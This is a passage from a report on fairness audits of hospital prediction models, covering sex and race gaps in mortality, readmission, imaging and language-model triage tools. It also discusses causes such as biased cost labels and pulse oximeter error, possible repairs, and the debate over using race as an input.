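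The audit also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the patients a model flags go on to die. This was 0.62 for white patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. The AUROC gap of 0.03 is probably a better guide to the size of the problem than these larger gaps, because the precision-recall value depends on the death rate. A model that guesses at random gets a value equal to the death rate, which was 13% overall and 9% among Black patients. The audited model did about five times better than guessing both in Black patients and in the test set as a whole. Asian patients made up 2% of the data and Hispanic patients 3%, which is too few to judge how well the model works for them.

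A larger Canadian data set showed a similar result for sex. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model that predicts death within 14 days, built on data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. Its performance varied by age and diagnosis but was consistent between the sexes. The researchers did not compare racial groups.

Early warning scores estimate whether a patient on a ward is about to get worse. According to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, developers had not tested most current scores in important subgroups. One example is Epic's Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals have adopted since 2017. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model*, Byrd and colleagues (2023) note that Epic does not report the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. They tested it on 13,737 patients at eight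 hospitals in the American Midwest and found that bias measures were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

Tests on past records leave out what staff do with an alert. Researchers therefore studied CHARTwatch in use at a large academic hospital, which ran the model on its general medicine wards from late 2020 to predict death or transfer to intensive care. They compared patients by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood. CHARTwatch caught a similar share of deteriorating patients in each group. False alarms were more common among the oldest patients but did not differ meaningfully between women and men. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% before the launch to 1.6% after, though the change was not statistically significant within any single group. Among homeless patients,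 the share with a new order on whether to attempt resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, probably because the alert came with a set procedure that prompted staff to discuss resuscitation.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care during those years may have contributed. The hospital also lacked reliable records of race, so the researchers used the make-up of each patient's neighbourhood instead and could not tell whether CHARTwatch works as well for Black patients as for white patients. Even so, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, lists their study among the 8 of 121 that fully reported on equity. Another 105 did not mention it.

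Evaluators judged a model in a children's intensive care unit fair because its race gap, though large, was not statistically significant. *P-WIN deployment* reports that the model caught 72% of critical events in boys and 73% in girls. It caught 83% in white children (95% interval 72% to 93%) and 57% in Black children (33% to 81%), a difference with a P value of 0.07. The wide interval for Black children suggests they had fewer than 20 events. The true gap could be almost nothing or about 50 percentage points, so the hospital should treat the question as open and keep recording results by race.

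*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* also found no gap in a sepsis model. Neither race and ethnicity nor gender helped to explain the model's output once the analysis accounted for sepsis itself, and errors were no more common among patients who were not white or not male. However, the error check pooled everyone who was Hispanic or not white, so it could miss problems in one small group. The study also covers a single model, so it is weak evidence about the sepsis alarms that hospitals buy from software companies. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* likewise reports no major gaps by sex or race in a model for intensive care, but warns that the model may still underestimate risk for patients whose care is fragmented, because hospitals may have recorded less data about them.

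### Readmission

American hospitals have had a financial reason to predict readmissions since 2012, when Medicare began to penalise those with too many. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* found that four of the tools they use had received little or no evaluation for bias, although each had been available for more than a decade.

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested three tools on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. LACE and HOSPITAL are simple point scores. The researchers left two blood tests out of HOSPITAL because the data lacked them. The third tool, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), uses age and more than 100 medical conditions. The researchers ran it with its published coefficients and again after retraining it on half of the local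 patients.

| Tool | Sensitivity, Maryland (white / Black) | False positive rate, Maryland | Sensitivity, Florida (white / Black) | False positive rate, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 28% / 37% | 11% / 16% | 29% / 40% | 12% / 18% |
| HOSPITAL, modified | 25% / 31% | 10% / 12% | 29% / 41% | 12% / 14% |
| CMS, published | 66% / 76% | 43% / 54% | 53% / 72% | 34% / 47% |
| CMS, retrained | 69% / 74% | 31% / 35% | 59% / 72% | 30% / 38% |

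Every tool identified a larger share of readmissions among Black patients than among white patients. Every tool also flagged more Black patients than white patients who were not readmitted. AUROC was the same in both groups or higher for Black patients. On these numbers alone, the tools seem to miss too many white patients and give places to Black patients who do not need them.

Much of this gap would be expected from the difference in readmission rates. Black patients had higher rates of unplanned readmission than white patients in both states, at 12.8% versus 11.1% in Maryland and 17.1% versus 13.9% in Florida. The published figures also imply that a LACE flag in Maryland indicated nearly the same risk for both groups, with about 24% of flagged white patients and 25% of flagged Black patients readmitted.

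Wang, Weiner and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the records may not reflect need. White patients may return to hospital more readily for minor problems. Some Black patients whom the records show as wrongly flagged may have needed to return but stayed at home or gone to an out-of-state hospital, which the data do not cover. The Black patients had more chronic illness and longer stays, which fits this explanation, but the data cannot confirm it. If it is right, a hospital that cut the places that appeared wasted would take help away from the sicker group.

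The gaps were also smaller in hospitals with a larger share of Black patients, and for LACE and HOSPITAL they reversed in Florida hospitals where most patients were Black. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, both groups had higher readmission rates than average, so smaller gaps did not mean better care. Retraining the CMS model on local data narrowed the gap in sensitivity from 10 points to 5 in Maryland and from 19 to 13 in Florida.

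Markus, in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, used Dutch primary care records to compare how models performed for women and men. The models predicted readmission within 30 days for 44,938 patients and dementia within five years for 30,985 people aged 55 to 84. The better readmission model had an AUROC of 0.623 for men and 0.631 for women, and the better dementia model had an AUROC of 0.849 for men and 0.838 for women. Error rates differed more between the sexes. The readmission model had lower sensitivity and fewer false positives for women, as expected, because a smaller share of women were readmitted (9.8%, against 12.2% of men). The dementia model had higher sensitivity and more false positives for women, although dementia was slightly rarer among them, so different rates of disease cannot explain that result.

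Markus then trained separate models for each sex. AUROC stayed about the same or fell slightly, and the differences in error rates grew, especially for dementia. Only about 2% of the people in the dementia data developed the disease, so splitting the data left each model with a few hundred cases.

### Surgery

Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, used records of 59,047 patients aged 50 or over who had surgery at Stanford between 2012 and 2022. Their main model predicted delirium, or sudden confusion, which affected 14.9% of the patients. It had an AUROC of 0.78 but a sensitivity of 26%. When they retrained it without race, without sex or without type of insurance, its AUROC was still about 0.77. A second model, for readmission, identified 2% of the patients who were readmitted, so its performance was too weak for a comparison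 between groups to matter.

The researchers also checked whether similar patients got similar predictions. They matched each white patient with others of similar age, illnesses, type of surgery and other clinical details, then averaged how far apart the predicted risks were. The average difference was 7.4 percentage points between matched white patients and 11.9 between matched white and Asian patients. These averages don't include which patient's predicted risk was higher, so they don't show whether the model rated the Asian patients' risk too high or too low.

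Removing race from the model reduced these differences, which Xu and colleagues describe as an improvement in fairness. Part of the reduction is automatic, because a model without race has one less input that can make its predictions differ for two similar patients. The smaller differences don't show that predictions became more accurate for Asian patients or for anyone else.

The model's performance in smaller groups is hard to judge even with a data set of this size. The data set included 1,866 Black patients, about a fifth of whom would have been in the test set. If they developed delirium at the average rate, about 55 of them had it, and the model would have caught about 14 of those cases. The test set had 32 Native American patients.

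Roller and colleagues tested a model from a German centre that predicts whether a transplanted organ will fail within 360 days. AUROC was 0.95 for men and 0.94 for women. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women, but the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

### Heart tracings and lung scans

Some diagnostic models read a raw signal or image and have no field for race or sex. In *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, Patel, An and Chen (2026) predicted heart failure from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their data covered 187,694 American patients with high blood pressure or a previous heart attack, of whom 20,029 developed heart failure. They compared a small network, a much larger one already trained on about 1.5 million unlabelled ECGs, and the same larger network trained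 from scratch.

The concordance index differed by less than 0.009 between women and men for all three models. The largest difference between racial groups was 0.050 for the small network, 0.028 for the pretrained model and 0.055 for the model trained from scratch. All three did best for Black patients, who also had the highest rate of heart failure, at 16.4% compared with 10.4% for white patients and 7.0% for Asian patients. Patel and colleagues suggest that the extra cases gave the models more to learn from. Asian patients made up 3% of the data, so their figures are the least certain.

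The small network was more accurate than the pretrained model in each of the three racial groups, and it had the best overall concordance index, at 0.800 against 0.791. The pretrained model had the smallest race gap, which Patel and colleagues present as a gain in equity. Choosing it for that reason would be levelling down, which means accepting less accurate predictions for every group to narrow the gap.

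The largest sex gap in AUROC comes from lung cancer screening. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested models on 5,911 CT scans from 3,492 heavy smokers in an American trial. Sybil, which reads the whole scan, had an AUROC of 0.88 for women (95% interval 0.86 to 0.90) and 0.81 for men (0.78 to 0.84). Women accounted for 42% of the scans, so under-representation does not explain why Sybil did worse for men.

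A second model, Venkadesh21, scores individual nodules, the small lumps that may be cancer. At a false positive rate of 10%, it detected 69% of cancers in white participants (65% to 73%) and 39% in Black participants (23% to 59%). The intervals do not overlap, and the clinical differences the researchers could check did not explain the gap. However, only 28 of the scans with cancer came from Black participants, compared with 530 from white participants and 6 from Asian participants. The next test should use scans from another screening programme with more Black participants, particularly because both models were trained on data from the same trial as the test scans.

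### Language models at triage

In most American hospitals, a nurse gives each patient arriving at the emergency department an urgency level from 1, for someone who needs resuscitation, to 5, for someone who can wait. Some hospitals are now trying large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to help assign these levels. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review of 23 studies of AI tools in emergency care, found that 18 dealt with equity in some way, but that formal evaluation of fairness was limited.

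*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether a patient's gender affected the triage levels that five language models assigned. The researchers built short case descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department, then copied each one, changing only the patient's gender and invented first name, which gave 9,346 pairs. They counted a flip when a model gave the two copies different levels.

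Flip rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Some flips are noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. For Gemini-3-Flash, noise accounted for about 0.4% of cases, far below its flip rate of 11.7%.

The direction of the flips matters more to patients, and it depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man (95% interval 1.90 to 2.44). The ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) for Gemini-3-Flash. Two models treated women and men about equally. Nemotron-3-Super, which had the most flips, gave the less urgent level to the man slightly more often, with a ratio of 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98). A hospital can't assume that one model's result holds for another.

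An ordinary audit by group might have missed the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1. When Young and Matthews compared the model's urgency levels with who was later admitted to hospital, calibration differed by only 0.013 between women and men. The paired test is more sensitive to this kind of bias because it compares each patient with themselves.

Removing patients' names, ages and genders worked better than asking the models to reason step by step. It cut Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, with only a small loss of agreement with the hospital's triage levels, and brought DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio to 1.00. When the researchers removed name and gender but kept age, DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio was 1.25. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the hospital's triage levels for all five models and increased flips for four.

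Young and Matthews did not swap patients' race but plan to do so next. They cite an earlier experiment on more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which a language model gave a lower severity rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as female. They also cite a test of nine models across 1.7 million outputs that found widespread bias by several social characteristics.

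Not every triage model shows a bias against women. Roller and colleagues tested a smaller model on German ambulance records and found that it caught 87% of the most urgent cases in men and 85% in women. Its urgent flags were wrong more often for women (84%) than for men (73%). The comparison is weak evidence either way, because a manual check suggested that about 30% of the triage levels in the data were wrong.

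### Weighing sex and race separately

The evidence on sex is fairly reassuring for models that use hospital records. Women and men each make up close to half of most data sets, so an audit of ordinary size would usually detect a large difference in AUROC. Even when the AUROC difference is small, a model can make different errors for women and men, as in the Dutch models. Sybil and language models at triage are the clearest exceptions, with sex differences in opposite directions.

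Race gaps need more cautious interpretation, because their direction often follows how common the outcome is in each group. Readmission and heart failure were more common among Black patients, and the models had higher sensitivity or ranked patients better in that group. Death in intensive care was less common among Black patients, and the model ranked them slightly worse. The lung cancer result is the most worrying race gap among these, despite the small numbers, because it breaks this pattern. About 15% of Black participants' scans showed cancer, compared with 10% of white participants' scans. That difference would normally raise sensitivity for Black participants, but Venkadesh21 missed more of their cancers.

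There is mostly too little evidence on Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients to conclude whether hospital models are fair to them. Several audits compared only Black and white patients, and others had no usable data on race.

| Task | Women and men | Racial groups | Still too uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | AUROC 0.88 and 0.90, not significant (Roller and colleagues); consistent in Toronto | AUROC 0.86 for Black and 0.89 for white patients, significant | Asian and Hispanic patients |
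| Deterioration | Similar sensitivity for CHARTwatch and in the children's unit | Epic's index 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients (Byrd and colleagues) | Black children (57% against 83% sensitivity); race for CHARTwatch |
| Sepsis | No gap found in one model | No gap found, with all minority patients pooled | Each racial group separately; commercial alarms |
| Readmission | AUROC 0.631 and 0.623, with lower sensitivity for women (Markus) | Sensitivity 5 to 19 points higher for Black patients, with more false positives (Wang, Weiner and colleagues) | Whether the records reflect need; groups other than Black and white |
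| Length of stay | No clear estimate | No clear estimate | All groups |
| Delirium after surgery | AUROC almost unchanged without sex as an input | Predictions differ more between similar white and Asian patients (Xu and colleagues) | Direction of the gap; Black and Native American patients |
| Heart failure from ECGs | Concordance within 0.009 | Gap of 0.028 to 0.055, best for Black patients (Patel and colleagues) | Asian patients |
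| Lung cancer from CT scans | Sybil's AUROC 0.88 for women, 0.81 for men | Venkadesh21's sensitivity 39% for Black, 69% for white participants (Gaur and colleagues) | Black participants (28 scans with cancer) and all smaller groups |
| Triage by language model | Two of five models undertriage women, one slightly undertriages men (Young and Matthews) | Race not swapped in the five-model test | Whether results carry over to other models |

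## Finding out why a model does worse for one group

A gap between two groups of patients can come from too little training data on one group, the hospital's threshold, or a bad label, among other causes, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. Retraining a model on more Black patients, for example, won't help if the threshold is the problem. Evaluators can't rely on software alone to find the cause, since Roy and colleagues' auditing tool missed planted gaps when its settings were wrong. They therefore need to know what each cause looks like in the data.

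### Hospitals that look like groups

Patients of different races often go to different hospitals, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between racial groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray models, each detecting one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. They fitted simple regressions to the output of nine public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Two hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford, had recorded patients' race. The researchers measured the performance gap between the best-served and worst-served of four groups: white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

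The race gap in AUROC was statistically significant in 40 of the 117 models when all the test patients were pooled, but in none of them within either hospital alone. All 552 Hispanic patients came from Boston and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing those two groups largely meant comparing hospitals. The median gap in false positive rate was 21 percentage points in the pooled data, 12 in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

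Age differences between groups can mislead in the same way. Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed significantly by type of insurance in 116 models, but in only 18 when the researchers compared patients of similar age. Most X-rays of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, came from people aged 60 or over. The number of models fell from 116 to 18 partly because the comparisons by age used smaller groups, which make any gap harder to detect.

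The first test is to compare the model's performance between groups within each hospital and age band. If the gap disappears, the model may still perform worse for one group in practice, because a hospital where it works badly may treat mostly Black patients. In that case, the problem should be fixed at that hospital.

Evaluators also have to count patients rather than images. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients at random, so that no real gap remained. They still found a gap in false positive rate 52% of the time when their test treated every image as independent, compared with 5% when it kept each patient's images together.

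### One threshold for groups with different scores

Within each hospital, the gaps in false positive rate remained. They were significant in 107 of the 117 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford, although no model had a significant race gap in AUROC. This pattern appears when one group's scores are higher overall. The model ranks patients equally well within each group, but a shared threshold gives the higher-scoring group more false positives and fewer missed cases.

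Among Boston patients under 40, for example, the median model wrongly flagged 28% of white patients' X-rays that did not show the finding, compared with 13% of Hispanic patients'. It also detected the finding in 70% of white patients' X-rays that showed it, but only 50% of Hispanic patients'. An evaluator who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the models favoured Hispanic patients. The evidence on missed findings is weaker, since no race gap in sensitivity was significant within either hospital. Still, in 60 of the Boston models, the same group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity, about twice as many as expected by chance.

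Checking calibration in each group shows what to do next. If the disease is more common in one group, that group's higher scores may be correct, and by the impossibility theorem some gap in error rates must follow. If equally ill patients get higher scores in one group, the scores are wrong and need correcting. Lotfinia and colleagues did not compare calibration, so their results locate the gap at the threshold but don't show whether the scores are correct.

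They also can't rule out a moderate difference in ranking. The median race gap in AUROC in Boston was 0.060, below the roughly 0.082 needed for significance. When the researchers added enough noise to the smallest group's scores to produce a typical gap of 0.042, their test detected it only a quarter of the time. It still makes sense to check the threshold before retraining, because doing so takes almost no effort.

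Changing how the encoder was trained made little difference. The median gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 9.6 points for encoders trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, 8.9 for encoders trained on the ordinary mix, and 9.3 for an untrained network. However, the researchers fitted the final regression and set the threshold on unbalanced data, so the experiment doesn't test balancing at those steps.

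By contrast, AUROC differed significantly between age bands within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. Changing the threshold cannot fix these differences because it doesn't change how a model ranks patients.

### A label that misstates need

The best-known case of a bad label is the cost-based tool that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems use such tools to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the tool's scores, its inputs and the patients' later health records, data that outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large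 academic hospital.

The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict their medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose score was at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

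The tool predicted cost well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and specialist care and more emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors.

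Researchers can test for a bad label by comparing the scores with a second measure of need that doesn't share the label's flaw. A count of diagnoses is imperfect for this because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings help because they don't depend on a doctor having recorded a diagnosis.

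Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. Each row of the table describes the 3% of patients whom one model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
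| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had much less effect on the models' ability to find costly or ill patients. The 26.7% share is also a more realistic target than the simulated 46.5%, which assumes that a hospital already knows how ill each patient will be.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

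The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build the improvement into a later version. According to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, the researchers then offered other developers free help.

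### A faulty measurement

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through a fingertip. Its readings can be too high in people with dark skin, probably because the pigment absorbs some of the light. Roy and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues that compared oximeter readings with oxygen measured directly in arterial blood. The study found that Black patients were about three times as likely as white patients to have an oximeter reading of 92% or more when their true level was below 88%.

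Early warning scores and triage tools use pulse oximeter readings as inputs. Suppose a ward's model adds risk when oxygen falls below 90%. A patient whose true level is 87% but whose reading is 93% gets no extra points, and staff can't tell from the record that the reading was wrong. An audit would show that the model underestimates risk for patients with darker skin, mostly in the range of readings where the error changes the score. Evaluators should therefore check the part of the calibration plot with the largest error as well as the average error. If the hospital also defines deterioration by a low oximeter reading, the label contains the same error and the audit may find no gap.

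Researchers can separate this cause from the others by comparing the readings with arterial samples taken at about the same time. Ideally, they also measure skin tone, since recorded race is only a rough guide to it. Training the model on more Black patients doesn't correct the readings. The hospital needs a better device, or an arterial sample when a wrong reading would change the decision.

Regulators have moved slowly. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that the first accounts of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors and patients in 2021, and in 2022 it began funding two studies that measured skin pigmentation objectively (FDA, *Pulse Oximeters*). After two advisory meetings, it issued draft guidance in January 2025 on how manufacturers should test and label oximeters for medical use.

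MedTech Dive reports that the draft also recommends that makers of oximeters already on sale check how well they work across skin tones, and that the agency plans a public list of those labelled as performing equally. The guidance does not cover consumer wellness devices, according to Consultant360. Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues, whose critique Medical Brief summarises, welcomed the draft but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless it is refined.

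By October 2026, the guidance was still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists its completion among the agency's second-tier priorities, which the agency will publish if resources permit. Some manufacturers have not waited. In July 2026 the agency cleared a new Philips sensor, for which the company gives a typical error of 1.6 percentage points across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). That single figure does not show whether the error is the same on dark and light skin. Hospitals that train models on old records will have the old devices' errors in their data for years.

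### Missing and sparse records

Patients who see doctors rarely, or who use several unconnected hospitals, have thinner records. Developers often fill in a missing test result with the average value, which makes an untested patient look typical. If a group has more missing values and a lower AUROC, the missing values may be the cause. To test this, an evaluator can delete values from the better-recorded group until both groups are missing the same share. If that group's AUROC falls to the other group's level, missing values account for the gap.

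Too few patients from the group in the training data can produce the same low AUROC. Retraining the model several times, with more patients from the group each time, can test for this. If performance is still rising with the last batch, collecting more records should help. If it has levelled off, the cause is probably elsewhere. Without this test, a group's share of the data is weak evidence of the cause, as Sybil's results for women showed.

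Developers can also add an input that marks a value as missing, which is better than filling in an average result. But the mark also reflects the care the patient received. A doctor who suspects heart disease orders a blood test, while a doctor who dismisses the patient's symptoms does not, so the result is missing. A model may learn that a missing result means low risk, which is true on average but wrong for the patient whose symptoms were dismissed.

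### A real difference in the disease

Even when the labels and measurements are accurate, the same finding can indicate different risks in two groups. Diabetes, for example, raises the risk of heart disease proportionally more in women than in men. A model with one weight for diabetes will overstate its effect in men and understate it in women. The model can look calibrated for each sex overall but still misestimate risk for men and women with diabetes.

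An evaluator can test whether the inputs relate to the outcome differently in each group by fitting a model in which each input's weight can vary by group, or by training a separate model for each group and comparing these with the shared model on new patients. If the separate models predict better, the relationship probably differs. If they don't, as in Markus's comparison of women and men, each model may just have had too few cases.

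Evaluators should check the label and the measurements before accepting this explanation, because errors in either look like a real difference between groups in a regression. An oximeter reading of 93% would predict death more strongly in Black patients than in white patients, and an analyst could mistake that measurement error for a biological difference. When the difference is real, the fix is to give the group a separate weight or, better, to measure directly whatever causes the difference.

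### Deleting race does not make a model blind to it

The cost-based tool had no race input, and its bias came from the label. Other inputs can also stand in for race. In a 2020 commentary, Kusner and Loftus explain that removing sensitive fields fails because most of the remaining data carry traces of the same history, so developers would have to delete nearly everything to be thorough. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the commentary in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. According to another paper in the reader, a person's address often predicts race fairly accurately.

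Models can also detect a patient's race from medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' recorded race from X-rays and reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. Obvious possible explanations, such as body mass index, predicted race far less well (AUROC 0.55). Doctors normally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so they would not notice if a model relied on it.

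A network that can infer race does not necessarily use it to predict disease. Researchers have developed tests for whether a model relies on such shortcuts, including a method by Brown and colleagues that trains a model on disease and the patient characteristic together to see whether the two are linked. Lotfinia and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gaps in false positive rate don't depend on the model learning race from text. They trained some encoders on X-ray reports after removing mentions of race, sex and age, and others on reports with an added sentence stating all three. The gap was significant in 25 of 26 models trained without the terms and in all 26 trained with them. Removing the terms was therefore not enough to eliminate the gaps, but race may still contribute to them because the images carried information about it in both cases.

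### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | How it works | Can it improve ranking within a group? | Does the clinic need the patient's group? | Cause it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration by group | Rescales each group's scores to match its observed risk | No | Yes | Scores too high or too low in one group |
| Group thresholds | Sets a different cut-off for each group | No | Yes | Unequal error rates at a shared threshold |
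| Reweighting | Makes patients from under-represented groups count for more in training | Sometimes | No | Unrepresentative training data |
| A better label | Trains the model to predict something closer to need | Yes | No | A label that misstates need |

Recalibrating a group's scores often has the same effect as giving that group its own treatment threshold. Suppose one group's scores are twice as high as they should be, so that a score of 40% means a 20% risk. A clinic that treats patients above 20% risk can either halve that group's scores or raise that group's threshold to 40%, and it will treat the same patients either way.

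When the scores are already calibrated, recalibration changes nothing, but group thresholds make the error rates more equal by treating patients from different groups at different levels of risk. In tests by Roy and colleagues, group thresholds narrowed the larger of the two error-rate gaps by 28.5 percentage points on average.

Thresholds can sometimes vary by a technical feature instead of by race. Lotfinia and colleagues describe how Lotter reduced a race gap in missed findings by using a separate threshold for each X-ray view (the direction in which the beam passes through the chest). Where this works, it is better than setting thresholds by race because it doesn't require the patient's race and addresses a more likely cause of the gap.

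Reweighting gives each training record a weight equal to its group's share of the intended population divided by the group's share of the training data. If a group makes up 20% of a hospital's patients but 5% of the records, each of its records gets a weight of four. This adds no new information about the group, because the number of patients in the data stays the same.

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tried reweighting by race on 101,766 hospital stays of American patients with diabetes. They compared two models that predict readmission within 30 days without using race as an input. The second model added the weights and indicators for missing values. On the test patients, the gap in flagging rates between the most and least often flagged racial groups fell from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points. But AUROC fell from 0.648 to 0.640, and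 sensitivity became less equal, with the lowest in any racial group falling from 44% to 29% of the highest. The intervals around those two percentages overlap widely because some groups had few readmissions.

The second model also had a better (lower) Brier score, 0.213 compared with 0.231. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened. Even 0.213 is poor, since 11% of the patients were readmitted and predicting 11% for everyone would have scored about 0.099. Both models gave risks that were far too high. The researchers added the weights and the missing-value marks together, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. In a separate test on synthetic Medicare claims, the gap in flagging grew from 69.3 to 73.0 points.

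Changing the label has the strongest evidence of the four repairs, because in the manufacturer's data it greatly reduced bias without using race as an input or making predictions of health worse. It is also the hardest to copy, because it requires a better record of need, which many hospitals don't have. Any repair needs checking again at each new site. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues across radiology, dermatology and eye disease, in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on data from elsewhere.

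## Deciding whether race should be an input

Group recalibration and group thresholds work only if the clinic enters each patient's race, but many hospitals have spent years taking race out of their formulas. Critics of race inputs argue that race is a poor stand-in for biology, that a race term can make the effects of deprivation look normal, and that it can steer care away from patients who already get too little. Defenders answer that a model without race can misjudge risk in the minority group, and that doctors should use whatever predicts illness. Both sides can cite real formulas because each side's premises are true of only some tools.

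### Race as a stand-in

Vyas and colleagues criticized developers for putting race into formulas without knowing what it stood for. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, argue that using race as a proxy for biology has led to unjust and harmful treatment of minority patients. They want tools to consider social and environmental factors instead. They call this approach "race-aware", but other researchers use that term for a model that takes race as an input.

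The economist Charles Manski replies in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that an input to a risk estimate must be statistically associated with the outcome but need not cause it. Grey hair predicts death without causing it, and a formula with no better measure of age could reasonably use it. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) adds that critics have not explained why a social category can't be a useful predictor.

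A variable can improve predictions without a known cause linking it to the outcome, but an association like that can fail without warning. A doctor who applies a race coefficient in another region or decade can't tell how much of it still holds. So it is sensible to ask for a plausible mechanism before including race. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, obstetrics and nephrology dropped race quickly because the biological justification in those fields was especially weak.

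Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), who defend using race as an input in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, accept that direct measures of genes or social deprivation could make it unnecessary. They cite newer kidney formulas based on cystatin, a protein in the blood, in which race adds nothing to accuracy. In The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, Manski and Mullahy describe the need for race as temporary. Jones, a critic interviewed for the same article, objects that doctors' use of race gives everyone else a precedent for thinking "that race is real". That harm would affect society more than the patient in the clinic, and the experiments on race inputs weren't designed to measure it.

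### Deprivation and the direction of a score

The argument about deprivation is strongest against race-specific norms, such as lung function norms that can make damage from pollution look normal. A race term in a risk score can have the opposite effect. If poverty makes heart attacks more common in a group, the term raises that group's estimated risk and brings more of its members over the treatment threshold.

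Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) warn in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that including race in a model may create a "smoke screen" by attributing poor health to something nobody can change, which makes it easier to neglect the real causes. Manski and colleagues respond with a two-stage model in which society can first spend money on preventing illness, for example through better housing or insurance, and doctors then treat patients based on the risks they have when they arrive.

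They give the example of a man with type 1 diabetes whose insurance won't pay for modern insulin. The doctor is right to prescribe an older kind that the man can afford, and can still campaign for better coverage. The example convincingly supports the doctor's decision, but it doesn't show that using race in the clinic leaves prevention efforts unaffected, which critics doubt.

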